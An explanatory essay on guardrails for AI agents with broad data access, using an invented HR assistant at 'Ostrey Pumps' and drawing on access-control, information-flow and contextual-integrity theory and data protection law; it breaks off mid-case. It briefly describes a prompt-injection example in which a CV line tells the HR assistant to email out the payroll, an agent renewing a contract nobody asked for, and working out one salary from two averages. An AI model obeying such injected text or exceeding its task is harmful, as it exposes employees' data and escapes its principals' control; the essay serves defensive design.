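# Behavioural guardrails for AI agents that are allowed to read data they should not disclose

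## The problem of an HR assistant that can read every salary

A behavioural guardrail is any control on what an AI agent does or says within the access it already has. Companies need them because an agent can often open far more records than it should share with any one person. Pay is the usual example. An HR assistant may need the whole payroll to do its job, but hardly anyone who talks to it should see all of it. Computer security has well-established ways to decide who may open a file, but methods for deciding what a language model may tell someone about a file it has opened are newer and less settled.

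### Five requests at an invented company

Suppose a fictional company, Ostrey Pumps, employs 600 people and runs an HR assistant that staff reach through the company chat. The assistant can read every pay record in the HR database. The head of HR asked for this access, the IT department approved it, and several of the assistant's duties depend on it. The chat system confirms who is typing, so the assistant has the correct name and job title for whoever is asking. In one week, the assistant receives five requests.

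1. An employee asks what a named colleague earns.
2. A payroll officer asks for that same colleague's salary, which she needs to correct a payslip.
3. A manager preparing a pay review asks for the salaries of her own team.
4. An employee asks for average pay by sex among people doing the same work.
5. An analyst asks for a team's average pay before and after one person joined it.

The database will return the data in every case. Yet most people would refuse the curious employee and help the payroll officer, although both want the same number. The average by sex includes no names, but if only one woman does that job, the average is her salary. The analyst's request looks even milder, but it also reveals one person's salary. If a team of *n* people had average pay *a*, and the average became *b* when one more person joined, the newcomer earns (*n* + 1)*b* − *na*, provided nobody else's pay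 changed. For example, if the average was £40,000 for four people and became £42,000 for five, the newcomer earns £210,000 − £160,000, or £50,000.

The requester is the person who asks, the data subject is the person the information is about, and the recipient is whoever receives it. The requester and recipient are usually the same person, but not if the manager tells the assistant to post her team's salaries in a shared channel. A requester's entitlement is what that person is allowed to receive or have the agent do, which is usually less than the agent can access. Over-disclosure is revealing what the agent should withhold, and over-refusal is withholding what it should give. An assistant that refused all five requests would leak nothing, but it would also leave the payslip uncorrected.

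Products on the market come close to this. The HR software company Workday says workers and managers can view compensation, payments and tax forms through its chat agent. Microsoft's *Set up the simplified Workday integration for Employee Self-Service* includes a template for fetching an employee's base pay. Salary may be too easy an example, because everyone recognises it as sensitive. In an HR test in *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents working together, the agents disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs but never disclosed pay.

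### What an agent is and whose permissions it uses

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* lists an agent's parts as a language model that makes the decisions, a loop that feeds it new information and prompts it for the next step, a memory, and tools, such as a database query or an email function.

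For the payslip correction, the model might receive the payroll officer's message and call the database tool, which returns the colleague's record. The record is added to the text the model is working from. Unless something intervenes earlier, that text already includes the salary when the model decides what to write in its reply.

To run the query, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, a key or a short-lived token, that proves to a system which account is calling. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes an agent's own rights, which are granted directly to it, from delegated rights, which it exercises on behalf of someone else. An agent with its own rights works through something like a service account, which is an account that belongs to a piece of software. An agent with delegated rights uses the user's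 permissions. Microsoft's *Agent identity* makes the same division, calling the first "unattended" access and the second "attended" access. In attended access, the agent's token carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions, and the agent can open only what the user could open.

Ostrey's assistant has a service account, whereas Microsoft's HR assistant always calls Workday as the signed-in user. According to Microsoft's *Upgrade an existing Workday integration to the simplified setup*, an older version used two read-only service accounts, but only to look up who the user was, and it already fetched employee data under the user's own identity. This kind of delegation stops a curious employee from reading a colleague's pay record through the agent, because the agent uses his account, which cannot open that record.

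For many tasks, a company should give an agent only the user's permissions. But that would break the request for average pay by sex, because the employee making it isn't allowed to open any of the records needed to calculate the average. Some component with wider access has to do the calculation. A narrow tool that returns only averages would be sensible, but the analyst could still use it twice and compare the results to work out one person's salary.

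Borrowed permissions also work badly when several people read the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer may see salaries but the other members may not, so an agent acting under the officer's permissions can reveal pay to the whole channel without exceeding them. Some products also cannot identify each user in time. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent shared by a team can use the end user's own connection in ChatGPT where an app supports it. In Slack, it generally relies on a shared connection or one belonging to the agent, because Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each person.

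Security advice can also lead to this problem. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns that agents often inherit their user's permissions, and recommends separate service accounts where feasible. This is good advice when the user has broad access. But when many people share an agent with a service account, the account's permissions no longer reflect what each person is allowed to know.

### What an access rule can settle

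Access control is the set of rules a system uses to decide which account may read or change which resource. The Coalition for Secure AI breaks each decision into four elements: who is acting, what they want to do, which resource is involved, and under what conditions.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. Everyone with the role "payroll officer" can open pay records, and someone who changes jobs loses the role and its permissions together. Attribute-based access control is more flexible. In the NIST guide to the method, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as checking a policy against attributes of the person, the resource and the requested operation, and sometimes of the surrounding circumstances. In the example in NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control*, nurse practitioners in a cardiology department get access because of their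 job and department, and a new nurse with those attributes gets it without anyone rewriting a rule.

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tests whether language models respect confidentiality within a company, using a short rule. Users may see all of their own data, and another employee's data only if they work in HR or supervise that employee. The test gives the models this rule in words, but a database could also enforce it. At Ostrey, the rule would deny the curious employee access to his colleague's data unless he supervised that colleague. It would allow access for the manager, and for the payroll officer if payroll counts as part of HR.

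The rule is harder to apply to averages. A strict reading forbids the average by sex, because the employee may not see any of the salaries behind it, while a loose reading allows both of the analyst's averages, because neither is anybody's personal record. An attribute-based policy could add a minimum group size, which would protect the only woman in a job. It would not stop the analyst from working out the newcomer's salary by subtraction if the team grew from 20 members to 21, because each average would pass on its own. *Contextual Candour* (2026) makes the broader point that traditional systems can restrict access to a whole document but cannot constrain how someone summarises its contents.

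NIST has not settled the matter either. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether a user is authorised to see the result. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and is taking feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Reading, entitlement and purpose

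The word "access" combines three separate questions: whether the agent may read the record, whether this requester may receive what is in it, and whether this disclosure fits the purpose.

At Ostrey the agent may read the record in all five cases, so permission to read does not distinguish the requests. Entitlement distinguishes the payroll officer from the curious employee, but not the officer correcting a payslip from the same officer looking up, an hour later, what her neighbour in the sales department earns. Her role, the credential and the kind of record are the same in both requests, and only the purpose differs.

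Employers have long judged whether staff may look at a record by their purpose in doing so. The Integrity Commission Tasmania's *Frequently asked questions part 2* advises people with access to work databases that good intentions are no defence, because a supervisor or auditor will ask only whether they looked up the information to perform their work duties. "Purpose" here therefore means the work task that the information serves. The temptation to browse is also familiar. Vink's *Employee browsing is a no-no* (2016), written for New Zealand's privacy regulator, opens with staff who search the company database for colleagues' pay, and warns them that browsing other people's private information is against the law. A company that gives a clerk access to the payroll also relies on the clerk's discretion, backed by training and the threat of discipline. If an agent takes over the clerk's work,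 something has to replace that discretion.

A permitted but inappropriate action is one that the agent's credentials allow but the norms of the situation do not. The best-known account of those norms is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which ties privacy to the norms of the context that information came from.

Guardrails are used to hold an agent to such norms. South says that conventional access governance determines who can reach which resource, while guardrails govern how an agent uses that access. In his example, an agent has permission to open a customer database, and a guardrail masks personal details before the record goes to the language model for summarising. The term covers very different devices. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* groups guardrails with instructions, the written guidelines that define how an agent behaves. So a sentence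 telling Ostrey's assistant to keep salaries confidential is a guardrail, and so is a separate program that blocks any outgoing message containing a salary. South's definition also includes limits on access to sensitive data, which others would call access control.

The line between the two is blurred in practice. Ostrey could set the database to release an employee's salary to payroll only if that employee has an open correction ticket. The purpose would then be an attribute that an ordinary access rule could check. This works well where the company already records its purposes as data, as a payroll office probably does for corrections. It works less well for chat requests whose reason is unstated or impossible to check.

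### Excess permissions and outside attacks

Two other problems often go under the same name. One is overly broad permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI lists giving agents broad, standing rights "just in case" among its main threats. A company should first remove any rights the agent does not need. This would help little at Ostrey, because a payslip correction can concern anyone on the payroll. The company could replace standing access with a short-lived grant for each task, which would reduce the exposure a good deal. But a person or program would then have to decide whether each request justified a grant, which raises the same questions of entitlement and purpose.

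The other is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a job applicant might plant a line in a CV telling the HR assistant to email out the payroll. The agent then uses its valid permissions for the attacker. Defences against this try to stop untrusted text from steering the agent, so they don't help with Ostrey's five requests, which all come from employees who are who they say they are.

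Research on leaks from agents has concentrated on such attacks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint team from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes instead tested three agents on 12 routine tasks with no attacker, including onboarding new employees. None of the agents completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. The team regards leakage in ordinary use as a separate problem from theft by outsiders. It also wants safety scored separately from task success, since an agent that fails before it reaches any sensitive data can look safe.

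An insider can also have bad intentions. Ostrey's analyst may know what the subtraction will reveal. Neither an identity check nor a search for hidden instructions would stop her, because she is a real employee using the assistant in the ordinary way.

### Actions as well as disclosures

The same problem arises when an agent takes an action rather than disclosing information. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one.

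OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle a contract renewal. The employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it upwards. The software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent can go beyond fixed rules but may lack the employee's sense of when to ask, so it may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. OpenAI proposes checking whether the renewal is part of the task the agent was given, regardless of whether the payment system would allow it. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built around requests of this type, the agent can likewise call every tool and must work out whether the organisation permits the request. OpenAI's remedy for the renewal is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for any new commitment, so that routine invoices go through and the contract waits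 for a person.

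## What theory says access control can and cannot decide

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a file of salaries whose owner might let a user see only the salaries under $15,000, or only statistics about the file, not individual salaries. It adds that a user might work out individual salaries from the statistics, and leaves that problem to other researchers.

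Saltzer and Schroeder define privacy as a socially defined ability to determine whether, when and to whom information is released, and focus on the mechanisms that help people achieve it. They call a release unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information. They thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Many researchers have since tried to turn more of those wishes into rules that a computer can check.

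### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

How much the principle achieves depends on how broadly a company defines the job. Ostrey's assistant needs the whole payroll to do all its tasks, but Ostrey could divide the work among small tools. One would take a ticket number and return a single record, another would return the records of a manager's team, and a third would return averages. The assistant would call these tools and never query the database directly. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can access the data and that outsiders can call only at fixed entry points.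 It is probably the most useful idea Ostrey could take from their 1975 paper. If the tools check who is asking, none of them will return a colleague's record to the curious employee, and the other requesters will still get roughly what they need.

But the tools cannot control what happens to a salary after they return it. Saltzer and Schroeder call such control "putting strings on information" and treat it as a separate, more demanding kind of protection. In their example, a person gives income details to a tax adviser, who should not pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted this, and found the mechanisms incomplete.

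### Labels that follow the data

In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out a theory of such strings. Most access control, she observed, governs immediate access to an object and ignores where the information can go afterwards. Her model gives every file, variable and user a security class. An arrow, A → B, means that information in class A may flow to class B. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything that a program computes from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and sends it to *b*, the flow is secure only if

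class(*a*₁) ⊕ class(*a*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*).

Denning gives the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records has the class {medical, financial}, so it may go only to someone cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a single lowest class that both can flow into, and every combination therefore has a definite label. Denning also considered a database of names and salaries, where a company could set separate controls on the names, the salaries and the pairing of the two.

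Applied strictly, the model would make Ostrey's assistant nearly useless. In two of the systems Denning describes, a program may read an object only if information may flow from the object's class to the program's class, and may write to an object only if information may flow from the program's class to the object's class. An assistant cleared to read the payroll could then write only to people cleared for the payroll, so it could not tell anyone else the date of payday. Other systems let a program's class rise as it reads. The assistant could then discuss payday freely until it opened a salary record, after which everything it wrote would carry that record's class.

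The ⊕ operator gives an average the combined class of all the salaries behind it, regardless of the calculation. A sum, an average and a straight copy of the same salaries are therefore classed as equally sensitive. Somebody at Ostrey would have to approve an exception that lowers the average's class to answer the employee who wants average pay by sex.

The model is better at catching information that leaks without being stated in any message. Denning's example is a line of code that sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. If *b* was not zero before, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An HR assistant could leak in the same way if it answers "no warnings on file" for employees with clean records and declines to comment on everyone else. The requester could then infer from a refusal that a warning exists.

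Denning presented her model as separating the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and concluded that a practical system needs controls on both. Her labels specify where information may go but don't record why someone wants it, so a payroll officer who is allowed to see an employee's salary to prepare a payslip can also look at it out of curiosity.

### The confused deputy

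Programs that act for other people raise a further difficulty, usually called the confused deputy problem after a 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

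The compiler had permission to access the billing file, but the customer did not. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and could not specify which to use for a given file. He proposes using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

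The curious employee at Ostrey is in the same position as the customer. He cannot open his colleague's record, so he asks an assistant that can, and the database checks only the assistant's service account. Delegated access, which Microsoft's HR assistant uses, prevents this by limiting the assistant to records the employee may open himself. The assistant still needs its own authority to get the average by sex. A capability that covers only the averages tool would provide that authority without exposing individual records.

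The payroll officer, however, is not exploiting a confused deputy, because her own authority covers her neighbour's record as fully as the record on the faulty payslip. Capabilities can determine whose authority the agent is using, but not whether that person should be using it for this purpose. Hardy's example also involves a different kind of harm, because the customer can cause a file to be destroyed. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* accordingly relates freedom from such attacks to integrity, which in information-flow theory concerns untrusted influence on trusted data. Disclosing a salary is a failure of confidentiality, which concerns protected data flowing to people who should not receive it.

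### Adding purpose and later use

Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed that access can depend on purpose. A warehouse's stock reports reveal how well its manager is doing, so it may be right to restrict them to people with a legitimate reason to judge his work. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed and discourages abuse. A form on which the payroll officer states why she wants a record would be a prescript.

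Purpose-based access control lets a computer check the reason for a request. A company attaches intended purposes to each kind of data and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "payroll" covers "payslip correction". Each request also carries a purpose, and the system grants it if that purpose falls under one of those attached to the data. Ostrey could release salaries for payroll and pay reviews but not for recruitment, much as the legal rule of purpose limitation bars incompatible uses of personal data. This separates the officer's two lookups as long as the purposes given are true. The system has to get them from what the user says, from the application she is working in, or from a record such as a correction ticket.

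Usage control extends the decision beyond the moment of access. A policy can impose obligations, such as deleting a file within thirty days, and conditions, such as working hours, and the system keeps checking them while the data is in use. The system can also update its records as people use the data. Ostrey's system could close the salary record on the officer's screen when the correction ticket closes. It could also record that the analyst has received one average and refuse her the second.

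Such a system can enforce its policy only inside software that it controls. A film rental service can do this because the player and the licence check are part of the same product. But once the assistant has told the payroll officer a salary in chat, the policy can't control what she does with it. The system therefore has to apply the policy earlier, when the agent composes a message or fills in a tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which information it may put into the call, for what purpose or to what destination.

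### Contextual integrity

An access rule lists who may use a resource, whereas contextual integrity concerns how information moves between people. Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. Charles Fried had earlier defined privacy as control over information about ourselves, and Ruth Gavison had defined it as a limit on other people's access to us (both definitions are collected in Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). Nissenbaum argued that the prominent approaches to privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public.

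Nissenbaum's context-based alternative builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which each area of social life has its own principles for distributing its goods. Nissenbaum (2007) acknowledges that her approach was not wholly new. Philosophers such as James Rachels had expressed similar thoughts, and lawyers and doctors had long followed confidentiality rules specific to their professions.

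The 2004 version has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what information belongs in a context, and norms of distribution, or flow, cover how it may move. A flow must respect both, according to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a summary of the theory. One of its examples is the legal burden that police must meet before they can obtain someone's detailed phone records. Later versions describe every flow by five parameters, which Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, set out as follows:

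- the data subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who transmits it;
- the recipient, who receives it;
- the attribute, or data type, such as base salary;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information flows, such as "in confidence" or "for payroll only".

A privacy norm has to specify the sender, recipient, subject, data type and transmission principle (the terms on which the data is shared), and it has to describe the people by their roles, as *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues. The question "Is this salary confidential?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the other parameters. When a payslip needs correcting, for example, the sender is the assistant acting for the HR department, the recipient is a payroll officer, the subject is an employee, the data type is base salary, and the transmission principle is that the officer will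 use the salary to correct the payslip. If she wants it only out of curiosity, sharing it becomes inappropriate, even though the other four parameters are the same.

On this account, privacy is different from secrecy. Nissenbaum argues in her 2010 book (excerpted by the university networking consortium Internet2) that a right to privacy does not mean people may control all information about themselves or keep others from seeing it. She says people mostly care that information "flows appropriately", so blocking an appropriate flow can also violate privacy. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) gives the example of patients who are unable to tell their doctors about their health. By the same reasoning, an assistant that refuses to help with the payslip fails at privacy as well as customer service.

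To apply the theory, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider identify the context, describe the information flow, and find the norms that govern it. The analysis ends if the flow conforms to those norms, but a flow that breaks one may be a violation and needs further evaluation. This procedure favours established norms by default. *Position* (2025), a paper on applying the theory to language models, explains that an analysis uses a snapshot of the norms at a given moment, because norms change.

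Sometimes no norm covers an information flow, and these cases also need evaluation. An AI HR assistant could easily create one. Staff may have settled expectations about what a payroll clerk will tell a manager who comes to her desk, but none about a program that can answer the same question for every manager at once.

The evaluation covers the effects on everyone involved, including any shift in power between them; broader moral and political principles, such as fairness and autonomy; and the purposes and values of the context. A new practice can pass this evaluation even if it breaks an established norm, which may itself fail.

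### The five requests under a formal rule

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Their norms are either positive, describing flows that are allowed, or negative, describing flows that are not. A flow is appropriate if at least one permitting norm applies to it and it breaks no prohibiting norm. For a flow *f*, with permitting norms P and prohibiting norms N,

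appropriate(*f*) = [P₁ applies to *f*, or P₂ does, or …] and [*f* respects N₁, and N₂, and …].

To apply the rule to Ostrey's requests, suppose the company has adopted four permitting norms. A payroll officer may receive an employee's salary to correct that employee's pay. A manager may receive her own team's salaries for a pay review. Any employee may receive average pay by sex for people doing the same work, to check that pay is fair. An analyst may receive a team's average pay for workforce planning. Suppose the company also prohibits any answer that, alone or combined with earlier answers, reveals an identifiable person's salary to someone without permission to receive it. The assistant is the sender in every row.

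| Request | Recipient | Data subject | Data type | Transmission principle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's salary | Curious employee | The colleague | Exact salary | None given | Withhold: no norm permits it, and it breaks the prohibition |
| The same salary, for a payslip | Payroll officer | The colleague | Exact salary | Only for the correction | Disclose |
| A team's salaries | Their manager | Team members | Exact salaries | Only for the pay review | Disclose to her, but not to a shared channel |
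| Average pay by sex | Employee | Everyone in the job | Averages | To check that pay is fair | Disclose, unless an average exposes one person's salary |
| Team average before and after one person joined | Analyst | The team and, in effect, the newcomer | Two averages | For workforce planning | Disclose one average and withhold the other |

A good access rule could produce the first three results, as long as Ostrey records corrections and pay reviews somewhere the rule can check. The last two depend almost entirely on the prohibition, which is easy to write in English but hard to compute, because the assistant would have to know what each recipient already knows and what follows from it.

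Barth and colleagues' logic lets norms refer to past and future actions, so a norm can require that an employee has already reported a wrong payslip, or that the manager will later delete her list. They say the model can express many of the privacy notions in American health, financial and children's privacy law. The 2021 survey *The Evolving Path of "the Right to Be Left Alone"* describes a later application to business processes, in which researchers checked that a process complied with the privacy rules and could still achieve its purpose.

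Such rules proved harder to enforce than to state. Barth and colleagues wrote their norms in a logic that can express a rule about all officers and all employees in one statement. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), their early enforcement methods handled only a simpler logic without such general statements. With five payroll officers and 600 employees, the simpler logic would need 3,000 separate statements to cover every pairing. Later researchers built monitors that check richer policies while a system runs, but only policies written in restricted versions of the fuller logic.

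The formula also treats gaps differently from the theory behind it. When no permitting norm applies, the formula forbids the flow. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder, who advised making refusal the default because people notice a wrongful refusal quickly but may never notice a wrongful release. If an employee asks the assistant to send her own salary to her bank for a mortgage, the formula refuses because none of Ostrey's norms mentions banks, although most people would see nothing wrong with the request. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider would treat the request as a gap that somebody has to evaluate.

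### Working out the newcomer's salary

Suppose the average pay on the analyst's team was £60,000 when it had four members and is £62,000 now that a fifth has joined. She calculates the newcomer's salary as (5 × £62,000) − (4 × £60,000), or £70,000. If a separate tool supplied the averages, neither she nor the assistant has opened the newcomer's individual record.

An access log would show two permitted requests for statistics. Denning's labels would have blocked the first average, since it carries the combined class of four salaries, but only by forbidding all averages. Once Ostrey approves an exception for averages, the analyst can do the subtraction mentally, where no label applies. Contextual integrity also has trouble with this case. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* concedes that individually appropriate flows can still yield inappropriate ones through clever inference, and Nissenbaum (2019),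 in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists aggregation and analysis among the ways digital technology disrupts established flows.

Ostrey could round its averages. If the tool rounds to the nearest £1,000, each reported average may be off by up to £500. The analyst's answer could then be wrong by as much as (5 × £500) + (4 × £500), or £4,500, but she could still make a good guess, because she would know that the newcomer earns between £65,500 and £74,500. For a team that grew from 20 to 21, the error could reach £20,500 either way, so rounding would give real protection.

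Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics to hide any one person's contribution, depends on group size in the same way. If pay at the company runs from £20,000 to £120,000, one person can move the average of a group of five by up to £20,000, and enough noise to hide that change would make the average nearly useless. In a group of 500, one person can move the average by at most £200, so much less noise is needed.

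For small teams, then, the assistant has to withhold one of the averages. A tool that records its past answers can do this for a single analyst. But two analysts could each ask for one average and compare them, or the first average might already be in last year's budget presentation. The tool would have to treat an average as disclosed to everyone once anyone had received it, and it still couldn't account for what people learned elsewhere.

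### Whether finer access rules would be enough

Every difference between the five requests could become an attribute in an access rule. A computer can store the recipient's role, the open ticket, the size of the group and the history of earlier answers, and check them all before it releases anything. On this view, a company would not need guardrails if it finished writing its access rules.

The formula from Barth and colleagues is already a policy that a machine can check in many cases. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a design for software that prevents data leaks, translates contextual norms into operational rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. A correct implementation allows exactly the flows that follow the norms. Fixed rules are also easy to test, and they produce the same result every time, which a language model may not.

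Part of the disagreement is about the term "behavioural guardrail", which covers even a one-line rule that checks outgoing messages. The substantive question is whether rules based on recorded facts can replace judgement about what a conversation means.

A stated purpose often cannot be verified, though this can sometimes be fixed. If the payroll officer can open correction tickets herself, she can invent a purpose by opening one for her neighbour. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different people. If only the employee with the faulty payslip could open a ticket, the officer would need an accomplice to invent a purpose. Where nobody records the purpose, a guardrail may do no better than a rule, because the model also has only the requester's word to go on. Dong and colleagues found that models can treat a claim that a task requires protected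 data as permission to send it. The problem of unverifiable purposes, though often raised, is therefore a weaker argument for guardrails than for keeping logs and having people review them.

Documents that mix sensitive and harmless information are a more serious obstacle. A payroll database keeps salaries in their own column, but an HR assistant may also read emails, interview notes and performance reviews, where a sentence about someone's pay sits next to harmless remarks about a project. A single permission for the whole document either blocks the harmless remarks or reveals the pay. *Contextual Candour* argues that tagging every passage with fine-grained permissions is impractical across the millions of documents a large company holds. It also suggests that keyword classifiers or language models could sort records by sensitivity in advance, at least to prepare training data. Such sorting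 gets easier as models improve, but it would still depend on a model's judgement, made at an earlier stage, about what each passage reveals.

The third reply concerns answers that the agent composes. *Contextual Candour* notes that a generated answer does not exist as a document beforehand, so nobody has given it permissions, and that it may contain conclusions found in none of its sources. Suppose the curious employee asks whether he should apply for his colleague's job, and the assistant tells him it would be a big step up in pay. That sentence contains no figure and matches no row of the database. Denning's theory labels it with the combined class of everything that went into it, but this label is usually far too strict. If the assistant had read the salary along the way, the same rule would also stop it from telling him which qualifications the job requires. To release the harmless answer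 and hold back the other, something has to examine what each one reveals. Working information-flow systems reduce this problem by tracking more precisely which data influenced which output, but somebody still has to decide when a derived statement is safe to release.

Hardy's experience suggests that writing more rules creates new problems. The last time he wrote down his system's conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made a previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. Ostrey would face the same two errors, over-disclosure and over-refusal, with every rule change.

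The objection is mostly right about the payroll database. Ostrey should put as much as it can into narrow tools and recorded purposes, since the model can't disclose a salary it never receives. The objection is much less convincing for free text and composed answers, which make up a large part of what an HR assistant handles.

### Norms that are vague, contested or unjust

Contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, according to *Trojan Horse*, an article on the theory's dangers. The article mentions a systematic study that found no dissenters among computer scientists who discuss the theory. But the theory depends on existing norms, and critics doubt that these are as clear or as widely shared as it requires.

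People disagree about norms, such as those for discussing pay. Some tell their colleagues what they earn, while others would be offended by the question. Even when everyone accepts that managers may see salaries for a pay review, they may disagree about whether a manager who is "thinking ahead to next year" is conducting one. Nissenbaum herself, working with the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, found the theory's notion of norms "difficult to precisely pin down", according to CPS-VO's progress report on their work, *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019). They made their formal model more flexible about disagreements over the facts, and planned to study the process that makes a norm legitimate.

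A norm can also be clear but unjust. If Ostrey's staff have always kept pay secret, and the women in one job earn less than the men, the secrecy helps to hide the gap. A theory that starts by favouring established norms seems to justify that secrecy.

Nissenbaum's answer is the evaluation stage, which allows the theory to support a disclosure that breaks with custom. Disclosing average pay by sex would break the custom of secrecy, so the theory calls for a closer look. Disclosure would help the women who are underpaid and shift some power from the employer to its staff. It would serve fairness and arguably the purposes of employment. In a large group, it would reduce individuals' privacy only slightly. The case for disclosing the averages is therefore strong despite the custom.

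The answer works less well against vagueness. The evaluation lists considerations without weighting them, so two reasonable people could use it and still disagree about whether colleagues should know each other's exact pay. A company can run an assistant without resolving that disagreement in general. It needs to decide what its own assistant may disclose, write the decision down, and have someone who can change it. The staff whose pay might be disclosed should have a say, because an employer may have its own reasons to prefer secrecy. The law also limits what the employer can choose.

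The assistant is in a poor position to make this evaluation during a chat, because it would rely on the requester for most of the facts, and the requester usually wants the answer to be yes.

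## What laws and surveys show about the norms for sharing pay

Law partly determines who in a company may learn what about pay. Data protection law limits the reasons for which anyone may look at a salary, and employment law requires some disclosures that custom would forbid. Much is still left for the company to decide, and the best evidence for those decisions comes from studies in which researchers describe a particular disclosure and ask people whether it is acceptable.

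### Purpose and necessity in data protection law

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of purpose limitation. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The same article sets out data minimisation, which limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. The United Kingdom kept both principles when it left the EU, so they bind Ostrey Pumps if it is a British company, as its salaries in pounds suggest.

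A new purpose can be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) requires organisations to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which they collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Ostrey can probably use salaries it recorded for payroll in a pay review, but looking up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity, as a payroll officer might, fails almost every part of this test.

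The regulation also applies earlier than many guardrails do, because its definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data as well as disclosing it. If the assistant loads the whole payroll to correct one payslip, Ostrey has arguably breached data minimisation even if the reply contains only the right figure. The same applies if an agent makes a premature read, opening a protected record before checking the condition that would permit it. An output filter checks a message before the agent sends it, which is too late to prevent either kind of read.

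American medical privacy law has a more detailed version of the necessity rule. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the task. As *Contextual Candour* notes, they must also restrict each workforce role to the categories of information its duties require. The rules call for standard procedures for routine disclosures, and for criteria and an individual review for unusual ones. The minimum-necessary standard does not apply when a doctor needs information to treat a patient, presumably because withholding it could do more harm than sharing too much.

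HIPAA doesn't cover payroll, since it excludes the records a hospital holds as an employer. But its distinction between routine and unusual disclosures would suit Ostrey well. The assistant could handle payslip corrections by a fixed procedure and send unforeseen requests to a person in HR.

### The officer who could open the database

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned the use of authorised access for a forbidden purpose, the kind of conduct that access rules handle worst. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database for about $5,000. The man who asked him was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

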